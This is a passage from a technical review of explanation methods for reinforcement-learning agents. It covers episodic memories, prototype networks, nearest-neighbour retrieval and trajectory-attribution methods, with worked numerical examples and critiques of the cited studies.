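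| Question | From tables (2020) | From networks (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| How settled is the choice of action? | Evenness of action counts | Evenness of the policy's action probabilities |
| How good is the situation? | Local minima and maxima of V | V itself, and its recent rise or fall |
| How far off was the prediction? | Average temporal-difference error | Temporal-difference error at each step |
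| How predictable is the outcome? | Evenness of next-state counts | Spread of the predicted outcomes |
| How much experience does the agent have here? | Number of visits | Agreement among several predictive networks |

The last row needs the most machinery. Several networks learn separately to predict the next state, usually from different random samples of the same replay buffer. Where the agent has plenty of experience, their predictions should agree. With K networks, the toolkit calculates familiarity as

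F = 1 − (2/K²) Σ d(s′ᵢ, s′ⱼ)

where d is the distance, from 0 to 1, between the predictions of networks i and j, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs. Two networks with predictions 0.3 apart give 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7.

Agreement between the networks is an imperfect substitute for a visit count, because they might agree about a situation the agent has never met if it is easy to predict or if they all make the same mistake. Many agents also have no such networks. Of the three agents that Sequeira and Gervasio tested, only the one controlling Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, had them. The other two, which played Breakout and a combat scenario in StarCraft II, had no substitute for visit counts.

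Sequeira and Gervasio recorded 1,000 runs of each agent after training, so these records do not contain the early failures found in the Frogger records. But they do show recurring behaviour. When the program grouped the Breakout runs by their average scores on these measures, one group consisted of 63 runs in which the agent lost a life in exactly the same way.

The new measures can be hard to interpret. The Hopper agent performed very well, yet its average confidence was −0.8 on a scale from −1 to 1. The StarCraft agent achieved its main objective in only 36% of runs, but had a confidence of about 0. A user who took low confidence for lack of skill would wrongly conclude that the Hopper agent was the less skilled of the two. Hopper's confidence was low partly because some of its choices hardly matter. Its confidence in moving the foot joint was lowest in mid-air, where the foot has little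 effect.

To explain unusual scores, Sequeira and Gervasio trained a separate model to predict the scores from 529 descriptive features of the StarCraft game. They then applied SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the features that contributed to it. In one run, the agent's confidence in directing its aircraft dropped suddenly around step 85. SHAP linked the drop to the aircraft turning away from the enemy's main building while the ground units were attacking enemy troops. Because SHAP was applied to the separate model, it shows which circumstances accompany low confidence, but the agent's own network may have been responding to something else.

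## Storing only the decisions that were hard to learn

History analysis records the agent's whole experience and picks out notable situations afterwards. An agent can also select situations during training and store only a few. In *Generating Explanations from Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Episodic Memory*, Blakeman and Mareschal (2022) built explanations from a small memory that fills up with states whose value the agent's neural network predicts badly. They took these states to be the key decision points of a task. Each explanation lists a few of these states in order, with the action the agent took at each. They compare it to instructions for baking a cake, which give the main steps but not the chemistry.

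### A network and a map

Blakeman and Mareschal (2020), in *A complementary learning systems approach to temporal difference learning*, designed the agent to learn better, not to explain its decisions. It estimates values in two ways at once. A deep neural network learns slowly and generalises, so learning about one square also changes its predictions for nearby squares. The agent therefore needs less experience where neighbouring squares are alike, but makes errors where a harmful square lies next to a safe one.

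A self-organising map, a small grid of units that each hold a point in the state space and the values learned for it, handles such exceptions. Correcting one unit's values does not change the others. The division follows a theory of the brain in which the neocortex slowly learns general patterns while the hippocampus quickly stores separate experiences. The map used in 2020 had 36 units for grid worlds of 100 squares, while the deep Q-network it was compared with kept a replay buffer of 100,000 transitions.

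At every step, the program finds the unit nearest to the current state and calculates a weight, β, that falls with distance. The 2022 paper describes β only in words, as an exponential function of the negative distance. Blakeman and Mareschal print the formula in their 2020 algorithm, where the weight is called η and the distance is squared:

β = exp(−‖m − s‖² / τ)

Here s is the current state, m is the nearest stored state, and τ sets how quickly the weight falls. The agent's value estimate is then

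V = β V_map + (1 − β) V_network

Suppose the network assigns a square a value of 0.8 and the nearest unit holds a value of 0.2. With τ at 10, as in the 2020 grid worlds, a unit one square away has a β of 0.90, and the combined estimate is 0.26. At three squares, β is 0.41 and the estimate is 0.56. At five squares, β is 0.08 and the map has little effect on the estimate, which is 0.75.

### How a state gets into the map

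The units start at random points. After each step, the program calculates the network's temporal-difference error and moves the nearest unit towards the state the agent has just left. With the 2020 settings, the unit covers this fraction of the distance:

0.01 × (e^|error| − 1)

An error of 0.1 moves the unit by 0.1% of the distance, an error of 1 by 1.7%, and an error of 2 by 6.4%. Its neighbours on the map move the same way, but less. Over many episodes, the units therefore drift towards places where the network keeps making large errors.

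The stored values change much faster. If the unit is close to the state, one visit can correct almost 90% of the error in the value for the action taken, so a stored value mostly reflects the latest visit. A unit's point therefore reflects a much longer stretch of the agent's history than its values do.

Blakeman and Mareschal checked whether the units end up where they should. In a maze where the agent only had to walk straight up, the ordinary deep Q-network did better than the agent with the map. When penalty squares blocked the direct route, the agent with the map did better, and its units gathered around where "move up" was the wrong rule. In another test, where the obstacle appeared after 500 episodes, the units then encoded squares just before it, and the agent with the map coped better with the change.

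They also ran both agents 30 times on each of 50 random grids. The agent with the map outperformed the other on most grids, but did significantly worse when its units could not move from their random starting points. This drop is good evidence that the error signal puts useful states into the map. However, these tasks contained little randomness, and Blakeman and Mareschal expect the map to help less where the same action can have several outcomes.

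### From memories to a list

To produce an explanation, the trained agent does one test run without learning. At each step, the program records the nearest memory, its value, β, and the agent's action. If the run used the same memory several times, the program keeps only the entry with the highest β, so each memory has one action. It also removes entries with a β below 0.5, because the network contributed more than the memory to those decisions.

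Suppose a run passes memory A three times, going up once with a β of 0.6 and then right twice, with βs of 0.9 and 0.7. It then passes memory B with a β of 0.4 and goes up at memory C with a β of 0.8. The explanation is "at A, go right; at C, go up".

How much the threshold removes depends on τ. With τ at 10, a memory passes if it lies within 2.6 squares of the agent, an area of 21 squares on a 100-square grid. Since the map has 36 units, one will usually be that close, and most of the shortening will come from keeping one entry per memory.

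The second task in 2022 was continuous mountain car, in which a car must rock back and forth in a valley to gather enough momentum to climb out. Its state is a position between −1.2 and 0.6 and a velocity between −0.07 and 0.07. With τ at 10, any two states in this range would give a β above 0.7. Unless the 2022 agents used a smaller τ here, the threshold of 0.5 excluded hardly anything. Blakeman and Mareschal got shorter lists for this task by raising the threshold to 0.75 and 0.99.

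### Teaching other agents

Blakeman and Mareschal inspected the lists and judged that they contained the essential decisions. In mountain car, one agent produced different lists depending on where the car started. From a point near the goal, a single push backwards gave the car enough momentum to reach it, while from farther away the car had to cross the valley more times.

The researchers tested whether the lists were useful by giving them to new agents at the start of training. When a new agent comes close enough to a listed state, it can adopt the listed action and value. If the agent has its own map, the program can load the list into the map and lock those entries so training cannot overwrite them.

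Blakeman and Mareschal trained 12 agents for 1,000 episodes on each of two grid worlds. The penalty was 0.05 for each move and 1 for some squares, and the reward for reaching the goal was 1. The researchers took a list from the best agent every 200 episodes and gave each of the five lists to 12 new agents. The agents given the final list solved both grids in about 250 episodes. This is quick, given that all moves were random at the start of training and the share of random moves fell to 10% only by episode 200.

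Agents with lists from earlier in training also learned quickly, but usually performed worse in the end. Blakeman and Mareschal conclude that explanations from novices can mislead. The locked entries probably added to the problem, because an agent that found a better move could not correct the bad entries in its map.

In mountain car, 50 agents trained for 1,000 episodes, and the lists came from 20 test runs of the best one. Fifty new agents each received one of these lists at random. They earned more reward on average than the original group, learned faster, and did not show its later decline. The best agents in the two groups performed about equally well, so the lists helped more agents find a known solution but did not lead to a better one. Help finding the solution matters because pushing the car reduces an agent's reward, and an agent that does not reach the goal early learns to stand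 still. The lists also helped agents that used a standard learning method without a map.

Another group received a list as long as the shortened one, but with memories chosen at random from those the best agent had used on its test run. In the grids, this group did only slightly worse than the group with the shortened list, and still learned much faster than agents with no list. In mountain car it did far worse. Blakeman and Mareschal suggest that a few random memories cannot cover a large continuous state space. The listed actions may also have contributed, because a random entry can have a low β, which means that the agent took the action some distance from the memory listed beside it.

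This comparison tests how the program shortens the list but not how it fills the map, because both groups received memories from the best agent's map. No group received states picked from that agent's run without the map, for example at regular intervals or, as in HIGHLIGHTS, by the gap between Q-values. Such lists might have worked just as well. The agents without a list are also an imperfect baseline, because the others received lists from the best member of a population and so benefited from the whole population's exploration.

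### From an artificial learner to a person

No people took part in these experiments. Faster learning shows that a list contains information another agent can use, but a person would use it differently. The new agents applied each entry to every state within a fixed distance, whereas a person has to work out how far the advice extends and may need to know why the car should go backwards before trusting it.

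Some of the benefit also came from the value included in each entry of the list, which the new agent can use to estimate the values of other states. Like a bare Q-value, it would mean little to a non-expert user. Blakeman and Mareschal suggest this as one reason why even random memories helped, since an entry's value is still informative when its action may be irrelevant to the final route.

Conversely, a person might understand the strategy for mountain car from one sentence about building up momentum, which wouldn't help an agent that needs exact positions and forces. The speed of the new agents therefore can't show that people would or wouldn't understand the list. Blakeman and Mareschal also acknowledge that people can only read the list if they can picture the states. Positions on a grid and camera images are suitable, but hundreds of sensor readings would first need translating into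 something people can picture.

The list also leaves most of a user's questions unanswered. It shows the actions the agent took at certain points, but not the alternatives or the outcomes of earlier attempts, so a user cannot tell from it why the agent did not choose a different action.

### Hard to predict is not the same as decisive

A large prediction error can come from chance. If a coin toss in some room earns the agent either 1 or −1, whatever it does, the correct value of the room is zero. Even a network that has learned this value will be wrong by 1 on every visit, so the room will keep attracting a unit of the map although no decision there makes any difference. A turn that is essential to the task, on the other hand, may not be stored in the map if it follows a pattern the network learned early. In the maze where the agent only had to walk straight up, for example, every step was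 necessary but followed the same pattern.

A high β also does not prove that the memory affected the action, since β only measures how close the memory was. The network might have selected the same action without it. In the grid worlds, a program could check this by setting β to zero and seeing whether the agent's choice changes, much as Johnson's Debrief removed features and reran the decision.

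In mountain car, this check would probably never show a difference. In 2020, Blakeman and Mareschal used a separate network to choose actions in tasks with continuous actions, and the memories affected only the value estimates that trained this network. If the 2022 agents worked the same way, deleting the map before the test run would not change the car's policy. The memories could have shaped what the agent learned, but they would not have been part of the decisions in the list.

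A memory also may not correspond to anything that happened. At an error of 1, a unit needs about 40 visits to cover half the distance from its random starting point to a state. Different states may move it in different directions on the way, so it ends up as a weighted average of its starting point and the many states visited. On a grid, that average may fall between two squares or on a square the agent never entered.

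Averages can be more misleading in mountain car. If the car passes the bottom of the valley at full speed, sometimes to the left and sometimes to the right, the average of these states is a car standing still at the bottom. A person would read this as a third situation, which calls for a different action from either of the others. The agent took the listed action on the test run, but it may never have been in the state listed beside it. The program could avoid this by listing the state the agent was in when β was highest during the test run.

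### Other rules for a limited memory

The simplest rule is to keep the latest N transitions, as a replay buffer does. This makes explanation harder because it discards the early failures that taught the agent what to avoid. Model-free episodic control, the lookup table of best returns, has a similar weakness. According to Blakeman and Mareschal, when the table is full, it deletes the least recently updated entry. An agent stops updating entries for places it has learned to avoid, so those entries are deleted first.

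Reservoir sampling gives old experiences a chance to stay in memory. In its basic form, the program stores one item and replaces it with the nth item it sees with probability 1/n, so the hundredth item has a 1/100 chance of being stored. Every item seen so far is then equally likely to be the one in memory, and the program never needs to store the rest.

If each item is a whole episode with its outcome, the sample is also representative. If an agent succeeded in 81% of 10,000 episodes, a random sample of 100 will usually show a success rate between about 73% and 89%, which is accurate enough for many explanations. But if a particular accident happened in only five of the 10,000 episodes, the chance that the sample contains any of them is about 5%. Uniform sampling therefore tends to lose rare events, including the ones a user is most likely to ask about.

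*Integrating Episodic Memory into a Reinforcement Learning Agent Using Reservoir Sampling* (Young, Sutton and Yang, 2018) replaces each state's equal chance of being stored with a learned one. The agent stores n past states and, at each step, recalls one of them to help it choose an action. A neural network gives every new state a weight between 0 and 1. The probability that the memory holds a particular set of n states is the product of their weights, divided by the sum of such products over all possible sets of n past states.

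For example, suppose three states have weights of 1, 1 and 2 (only the ratios matter) and the memory holds two states. The three pairs have products of 1, 2 and 2, which add up to 5. The third state is in both pairs with a product of 2, so it is in memory with a probability of 4/5, compared with 3/5 for each of the others. When a new state arrives, the program goes through the memory slots and decides at random whether to swap, using probabilities that keep this distribution correct. The work per step grows in proportion to n.

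If the agent recalls a state and then does better than its value estimate predicted, training raises the weight of that state and similar ones. If it does worse, training lowers the weight. The adjustment is based on the temporal-difference error divided by w and applies only to the state the agent recalled, so the program does not need the full history.

Young and colleagues designed this memory for tasks in which the current observation lacks information the agent needs, not for explanation. Even so, it has two advantages over the map as a source of explanations. Every entry is a state the agent actually observed, and each was kept because it proved useful later. For example, a signpost that the agent recalls at a junction would be a good answer to "Why did you turn left?" But the memory is no longer a fair sample, so a program cannot calculate success rates directly from it. It also tends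 to lose events that a person would want to know about but that do not help the agent act.

Sparse Bayesian learning selects experiences by whether a prediction needs them, and Mishra, Dao and Lee proposed it in 2018 for choosing which of an agent's past experiences to keep. The method predicts the value of a state from its similarity k to stored examples:

V(s) = Σ wᵢ k(s, sᵢ)

The method starts by assuming that each weight wᵢ is probably close to zero, and it fits the strength of this assumption separately for each example. If an example adds nothing new to the others, the fit makes the assumption so strong that the weight becomes zero, and the program can delete the example. The remaining examples are real experiences that each contribute to the value estimate.

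This makes the memory compact but discards repeated experiences. If the robot has gone through the same door fifty times with the same result, one or two examples are enough to predict the value, so the memory does not keep the rest. The program then cannot tell a user how often the robot has tried the door unless it keeps a separate count. The selection also depends on the similarity function, because two situations it treats as alike will share an example even if a person would consider them different.

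### Replacing entries that are out of date

A memory can also fail by keeping outdated information. Blakeman and Mareschal point out that model-free episodic control keeps an action's best return in its table even if the action suddenly becomes harmful. Their own map can replace a stored value almost completely in a single visit.

Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether agents can replace old information when a task requires it. In one task, the agent walks through a series of corridors. At the start of each, it receives a signal to turn left or right at the end, and only the latest signal counts. They compared an LSTM, a recurrent network that learns when to erase parts of its memory, with a transformer that caches earlier internal states and two designs with more structured memory.

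With ten corridors of random length, up to ten steps each, the LSTM agents completed every test run. None of the other three designs succeeded in more than 1% of runs. One of the structured designs, in which old information fades at a set pace, succeeded in every run when all ten corridors were five steps long. It had apparently learned a rhythm that stopped working once the lengths varied. Recurrent networks that cannot control what they erase also succeeded in only some settings, which supports the view that the LSTM agents succeeded because they had learned what to forget.

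Erasing was not enough in a second task. Three coloured cubes were placed on a grid of 25 squares, and the agent had to fetch one colour after another while the other cubes occasionally jumped to new positions. It had to update its memory of one cube's position without losing the positions of the others, including cubes that did not matter yet. Every design scored zero on the two versions with several cubes.

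Shchendrigin and colleagues studied memory for acting, but memory for explanation needs almost the opposite. The LSTM does well because it discards the first signal once the agent has turned. If a user asks at the tenth corridor why the agent went left at the first, the explanation depends on that discarded signal. Blakeman and Mareschal's map can lose information in the same way when an obstacle appears. The units that move towards the obstacle may no longer represent the states that mattered before, and a list made afterwards describes only the new behaviour.

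A record meant for explanation should therefore add the new entry and mark the old one as out of date, noting the episodes in which it applied, much as Debrief kept a running list of changes. The agent can then act on the latest entry, while the program uses the older ones to answer questions about earlier behaviour. However, the memory no longer has a fixed size.

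## Retrieving the past experience behind a present decision

However an agent fills its memory, a program that answers questions about a decision has to find the entries relevant to that decision. These can be past situations that resemble the present one, such as earlier visits to the same door, or experiences without which the agent would now act differently. If the robot has gone through a door fifty times with the same result, all fifty visits resemble the present one, but removing any single visit would probably not change the decision. An accident in another room may be the reason the robot uses this door at all, although the two situations look nothing alike.

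### Looking up similar situations

Some agents search their memory for similar situations every time they act. The lookup table of best returns described earlier comes from *Model-Free Episodic Control* (Blundell, Uria and colleagues, 2016). They tested it on Atari games with no randomness and only thirty starting positions, so the agent often met the exact same state again. It found an exact match about 60% of the time in Q\*bert and 10% in Frostbite. In Labyrinth, a three-dimensional maze that starts the agent at a random place, the figure was below 0.1%, so the agent had to rely on similar states instead.

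To estimate the return of an action in a new state, the program turns the camera image into a vector, a list of numbers that serves as coordinates. Blundell and colleagues tested two encoders that reduced images of 84 by 84 pixels to 64 numbers. One computed each number as a randomly weighted sum of all the pixels, which roughly preserves the distances between images. The other was an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress images and rebuild them. The program keeps a separate store of past vectors and their returns for each action. In each store, it finds the k vectors nearest to the current one (k was 11 for Atari and 50 for Labyrinth) and averages their returns. It nearly always takes the action with the highest average.

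Pritzel, Uria and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Episodic Control*, made two changes. Their encoder is a neural network that learns from the rewards in the task, and close memories count for more than distant ones. A memory at distance d gets a weight proportional to

1 / (d² + 0.001)

Suppose a robot has three memories of going right in similar situations:

| Memory | Distance | Stored return | Share of the weight |
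|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.9 | 76% |
| B | 0.2 | 0.6 | 20% |
| C | 0.5 | −0.9 | 3% |

The plain average is 0.2, and the weighted average is 0.78. If all the robot's memories of going left have a return of 0.4, it goes left under the plain average and right under the weighted one.

Both groups built these agents to learn quickly. After 10 million frames of play, Pritzel and colleagues' agents had a median score of 55% across 57 Atari games, on a scale where 100% is human performance. A standard deep Q-network with an improved replay buffer scored 22%. By 40 million frames, or 185 hours of play, the deep Q-network had overtaken them, scoring 89% to their 83%.

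### From neighbours to an explanation

The memories these agents retrieve have an advantage for explanation over the record that Cruz and colleagues keep, because the agents, unlike those that record P_s, use them directly to choose an action. A program can measure how much one memory mattered by deleting it and repeating the calculation. If the robot in the example had no other memories of going right, deleting memory A would lower the estimate for going right from 0.78 to 0.39, just below the 0.4 for going left, so the robot would go left instead. In a large store, the next-nearest memory would take memory A's place and the effect would usually be smaller.

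This test covers only the stored entry. Pritzel and colleagues' agent also uses the same experience to help train its encoder, and it calculates new entries partly from old ones. Deleting memory A does not undo either effect.

A user cannot interpret an entry, which consists of a vector and an estimate of the return. The program would also have to store the original image or a link to the episode, and record how that episode ended. The estimate can include reward that the agent expected but never received, because Pritzel and colleagues add the rewards of the next 100 steps to the agent's estimate of all later reward.

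The program would also have to choose which neighbours to show. With 50 for each of Labyrinth's eight actions, a single decision can draw on 400 memories, but a user might look at only two or three. The obvious choice is to show the memories with the largest weights. If the user asks why the agent didn't take a different action, the program can show the nearest memories of that action, which are easy to find because each action has its own store.

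The explanation should include the distances too. A search for the three nearest memories returns three memories even if the agent has never been anywhere similar. The weights do not show this, because they always add up to 100%. Three memories at a distance of 5 each get a third of the weight, as would three at a distance of 0.1. Without the distances, a user would mistake a guess about unfamiliar surroundings for a decision based on close precedents.

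Both papers report scores and learning speed, and neither tests whether the retrieved memories help a person understand the agent.

### Prototypes that people can recognise

A smaller set of examples is easier to present. *Towards Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-Friendly Prototypes* (Kenny, Tucker and Shah, 2023) describes a network that wraps around an existing neural agent and makes it decide by comparing the current situation with a few prototypes, which are example situations that people can recognise. For a car, a typical left-hand bend could be a prototype for steering left, and the program would explain a left turn by showing the bend that the situation resembled. People supply the prototypes in the original design, although later versions learn them.

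Kenny and colleagues report that their agents performed no worse than agents without prototypes. In their user study, people with access to the prototypes were better at judging when to trust the agent, and did better at the task, than people with standard explanations or none. Explaining by resemblance can therefore help people, at least when someone has chosen the examples for them.

A prototype does not have to be an experience the agent learned from, and the same prototype may be used for thousands of decisions. It shows how the agent classifies the current situation, but not what happened on earlier occasions. Kenny (2024) later moved further from stored examples with a network that explains a self-driving car's behaviour through concepts people understand. In tests on a real car, the explanations helped the human driver predict what the car would do.

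### Where lookup fails

An exact search compares the current vector with every stored one, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of entries. In Labyrinth, Blundell and colleagues kept up to 100,000 entries for each of the eight actions. Comparing the current vector of 64 numbers with 800,000 others takes about 51 million subtractions, and the agent acts 15 times a second. This matters more for acting than for explaining, since a program that only explains needs to search only when someone requests an explanation.

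Pritzel and colleagues kept up to 500,000 memories per action and searched them approximately, using a kd-tree. The tree splits the entries in half by one coordinate, then splits each half by another, and so on, so that the program can search the most promising branches and skip the rest. About 19 rounds of halving separate 500,000 entries. If the vectors have 64 coordinates, the splits along any branch use fewer than a third of them, and a close match can end up in a branch that the program never searches.

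An average over 50 memories changes little if the search misses a few of them. But an explanation that shows only the closest memory will be wrong if the search misses that one. The program could run an exact search when the user asks for an explanation, but this might find a memory that the agent did not use when it acted. To report what influenced the decision, the program has to log the retrieved memories when the agent acts, before the agent overwrites them or adds new ones.

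Distances also become less informative as vectors get longer. Take points whose coordinates are independent random numbers between 0 and 1. The squared difference between two such numbers averages 1/6, so with n coordinates the typical distance between two points is about √(n/6). It keeps growing with n, but the standard deviation of the distances hardly changes:

| Coordinates | Average distance | Standard deviation | Ratio |
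|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 48% |
| 64 | 3.3 | 0.24 | 7% |
| 7,056 (every pixel) | 34 | 0.24 | 0.7% |

Among 1,000 stored points with two coordinates each, the nearest point is typically about 3% as far away as the average one. With 64 coordinates, it is about three-quarters as far away. A program would still return it as the best match, though it is not much more similar than a memory picked at random.

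This is a worst case. Images from a game are far from random, and their vectors vary in many fewer ways than 64 independent numbers would. Both agents' scores show that their searches found useful memories despite this effect. The effect is still a reason to check how much closer the best match is than an average entry before showing it to anyone.

Stored vectors also go out of date if the encoder keeps learning, because it may give the same image different coordinates after more training. The agent can then fail to recognise a situation it has stored. Pritzel and colleagues rely on the encoder changing slowly, and training also adjusts the stored vectors. Blundell and colleagues avoided the problem by fixing both encoders before the agent started to learn. But they trained the autoencoder on images from random play, and in Frostbite, where random play does not get far, it did noticeably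 worse than random projection. When explaining a finished agent, it is simpler to encode all the images again with the final network, if the program has kept them.

The hardest problem is that situations that look alike can require different actions. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, and an enemy appears as a white object of 4 by 4 pixels on a black background. The squared distance between the images before and after it appears is 16. If all 7,056 pixels instead get brighter by 0.05, the squared distance is 7,056 × 0.05², or about 17.6. By this measure, a slight change in lighting makes more difference than the enemy's arrival. Blundell and colleagues warn that lighting, wall textures and scrolling backgrounds can make image comparisons misleading. In one of their mazes, a coloured cue at each junction shows whether to turn left or right, so two visits that differ only in the cue can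 require opposite turns.

A learned encoder can put more weight on the details that matter. Pritzel and colleagues found that their agent outperformed the earlier one by an especially large margin in games where a few pixels determine the value of each action. *ProtoX*, which explains a trained agent through prototypes, handles the opposite case, where the agent takes the same action in states that look different. It measures visual similarity separately from scenario similarity. With learned similarity, however, a user may see two unlike pictures and not know what makes them similar to the agent. The explanation then has to point out what they have in common, as Arzate Cruz and Igarashi's game-playing system did by naming two shared features.

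### Removing records from an estimate

The influence of a piece of experience can be measured by working out what would change if it were missing. This is easiest when a formula gives the answer. *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions* (Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues, 2020) applies the idea to estimates of how well a policy would do, based on data collected under a different policy. Hospitals need such estimates because they cannot try a treatment policy on patients just to see how it performs.

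The method finds the recorded transitions whose removal would change the estimate most and shows them to experts. Suppose an estimate is the average result of ten patients, nine with a score of 0 and one with a score of 10. Removing the patient who scored 10 lowers the estimate from 1 to 0, while removing any other patient raises it only to 1.11. A doctor should therefore check the record of the patient who scored 10 before anyone relies on the estimate.

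Real estimates are more complicated than an average, but Gottesman and colleagues worked out how to calculate each transition's influence exactly for several common types of estimate, without repeating the evaluation for every removal. In tests on medical simulations and intensive-care records, the method revealed weaknesses in the evaluations. However, it only explains an estimate of a policy's quality, and explaining why the policy recommended a particular drug would require a different method.

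### Retraining without part of the past

Deshmukh, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories*, explain single actions by retraining the agent. They work with offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns from a fixed collection of recorded trajectories (sequences of observations, actions and rewards) and does not interact with its surroundings during training. Ideally, they would find the smallest set of trajectories whose absence changes the action. But even their smallest collection, of 60 trajectories, has about 10¹⁸ possible subsets. They therefore remove trajectories in groups:

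1. A neural network that processes sequences turns each trajectory into a vector, the average of its outputs for every observation, action and reward.
2. A clustering algorithm groups similar vectors and decides how many clusters to make.
3. The program computes one vector for the whole collection, and one for the collection without each cluster.
4. It trains a new agent on each reduced collection, with the same settings and initial weights as the original.
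5. For the state in question, it compares the new agents' actions with the original one. It attributes the decision to the cluster whose removal changed the action most. If several tie, it picks the one whose removal changed the collection's vector least.

Suppose the original agent goes right. It still goes right without cluster A, but goes up without cluster B or C. B and C tie, and if removing B changes the collection less than removing C does, the program attributes the decision to B and shows the user a few trajectories from it.

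Deshmukh and colleagues tested this on a grid world with lava, the submarine game Seaquest, and HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. In the grid world, they attributed one decision to go right partly to a trajectory that ran nowhere near the agent's square, so a search for similar situations would not have found it.

In the grid world, removing a cluster changed the action in 2% to 14% of the states, depending on the cluster. The ten percentages add up to 82%, so in at least 18% of the states no removal changed the action. All the clusters tie in those states, but the procedure as printed still selects one. A better answer would be that no single cluster was responsible.

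Seaquest has the opposite problem. The results for three of its eight clusters show it best:

| Cluster removed | Estimated return from the start | Actions changed | Share of attributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.0 | – | – |
| 3 | 3.0 | 94% | 3% |
| 5 | 87.3 | 93% | 31% |
| 7 | 89.2 | 92% | 26% |

The new agent chose a different action about nine times in ten, whichever of the eight clusters was missing. Seaquest has 18 actions, and two players choosing among them at random would disagree 94% of the time. Changes this frequent suggest that retraining itself makes the agent unstable, and they are weak evidence of which cluster mattered. One could test this by retraining without a random set of trajectories the same size as each cluster and counting how many actions change.

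The attributions also look odd when compared with the estimated returns. Deshmukh and colleagues write that the original agent's estimated return matches or exceeds that of every retrained agent, but the agents retrained without cluster 5 or without cluster 7 had higher estimates. Those two clusters received more than half of the attributions, while cluster 3, whose removal made the estimate collapse, received 3%. The tie-breaking rule may be part of the reason, since removing cluster 5 or cluster 7 changed the collection least.

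### People and reproductions

In a pilot study, ten people who fully understood the grid world saw an action and picked the trajectory that best explained it. The options included the method's choices, a random trajectory and one from a different cluster. Participants picked one of the method's choices 70% of the time. In a second task, they marked every trajectory they thought was relevant. One of the method's two choices was marked by nine of the ten participants, but the other was marked about as often as a random trajectory. If the first task also offered two of the method's choices among four options, guessing would have scored 50%.

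Deshmukh and colleagues interpret the 70% as good agreement between people and the method, and the other 30% as people failing to identify what influenced the agent. Under this interpretation, both results count in the method's favour. The study measured whether people's guesses matched the attributions, but not whether seeing the attributions helped anyone predict the agent's behaviour or notice its mistakes.

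Two groups tried to reproduce the work, but the original code was available only for the grid world. Abdel Sadek, Nulli and colleagues (2024), whose paper has the same main title as the original, *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'*, found partial support for three claims: removing trajectories lowers the estimated return, the trajectories in a cluster show similar behaviour, and distant trajectories influence decisions. Their values for Seaquest differed from the published ones, and the claim about returns did not hold in Q\*bert. They could not support the claim that people correctly identify the attributed trajectories.

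Feng, Bot and colleagues (2024) were more positive in *Reproducibility Study of "Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories"*, concluding that the method works. But in their larger human study, people found the explanations harder to interpret in more complex environments, which is a serious limitation for a method meant to extend influence analysis beyond small tasks.

A long trajectory can contain several kinds of behaviour, so a user who sees a whole game of Seaquest has to guess whether the surfacing for oxygen or the shooting is meant to explain the action. Deshmukh and colleagues cut the Seaquest games into pieces of 30 steps, which may split one manoeuvre in two or join parts of different ones. Rishav, Nath and colleagues (2025), in *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, look for meaningful segments of behaviour in the recorded data and attribute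 actions to them. *Know your Trajectory* (2025) notes that clusters can be hard to interpret, and ranks whole trajectories by an importance score calculated from the agent's value function.

### Agents that gather their own data

The robot in the six rooms learned online, from its own attempts, which makes the influence of each experience harder to define. Hu and Wu (2025) point out in *A Snapshot of Influence* that each experience in online learning changes the agent and therefore the data it collects next. Existing attribution methods assume a fixed dataset.

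*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) separates two questions about missing data that have the same answer for a fixed dataset but can have different answers for a learner that shapes its own data. Suppose the robot in the six rooms first reaches the table by the left-hand route, gets into the habit of going left, and succeeds there another hundred times. The first question is what it would do now if training had skipped the first success but kept all the later episodes. It would almost certainly still go left, because the other hundred successes remain. The second question is what it would do if the first success had never happened. It might then have found the right-hand route first and gone right ever since. A user who asks how the robot came to prefer the left is probably asking the second question, but the record contains only the episodes that followed the first success.

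Hu and Wu avoid most of this difficulty by asking a narrower question. They study PPO, a widely used algorithm that collects a batch of experience, updates the agent, then collects a new batch. Their framework relates a saved version of the agent to the records in its most recent batch. They used it to diagnose learning problems, to follow how a behaviour formed, and to filter out unhelpful records during training.

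Attribution methods can estimate such effects without retraining by using gradients, which measure how a small change in each weight would affect an output. Suppose a record changed two weights of a network by 0.02 and −0.01, and the gradient of the logarithm of an action's probability is 3 for the first weight and 1 for the second. The record's effect is about 0.02 × 3 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.05, so it made the action about 5% more likely. The estimate is accurate only for small changes, and it leaves out the record's effect on later batches.

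*RL-IF* (October 2026) criticises earlier online methods as local and heuristic. It defines a record's influence as the effect of leaving it out over several rounds of training, including the effect on later data. It approximates this quantity because calculating it directly would take a lot of compute. Its practical application is again a filter that selects better training data. Better training is evidence that the scores identify helpful and harmful records, but it does not show that a person could understand an action from the highest-scoring records.

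### What the answers cost

The methods differ mainly in how much work they need before anyone asks a question:

| Method | Work in advance | Work per question |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | Encode and store each state | Search the store for each action |
| Prototypes | Choose the prototypes and train the network around the agent | Compare with a few prototypes |
| Retraining without each cluster | 8 to 10 extra training runs | Get one action from each new agent |
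| Retraining without each trajectory | 60 to 1,000 extra training runs | Get one action from each new agent |
| Gradients for the latest batch | Save the agent and its batch | Compute gradients for the action and the records |

If one training run took an hour, retraining without each of the eight Seaquest clusters in turn would take eight hours, and retraining without each of the 717 original trajectories would take a month. These runs can reuse the recorded data, but an online agent would have to collect new experience after every removal, which for a physical robot means repeating its training in the real world. Two runs also differ by chance even when nothing has been removed, so each comparison would need several runs.

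Combining the two kinds of retrieval is a compromise that requires less computation. The program looks up the episodes most similar to the present situation, retrains once without any of them, and checks whether the action changes. This takes one extra training run per question and tests whether the similar episodes mattered as a group, which a search alone cannot do. But it would miss the influence of episodes that the search does not retrieve, such as the distant trajectory in the grid world.

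## Storage and evidence as the state space grows

The six rooms give 18 state-action pairs, few enough for a program to count what happened in each. Most tasks have far more states, which causes two separate problems. The record can become too large to store, and the agent may try each action in each state so rarely that the record contains very little evidence about what that action does there.

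### What the counts need and what a log needs

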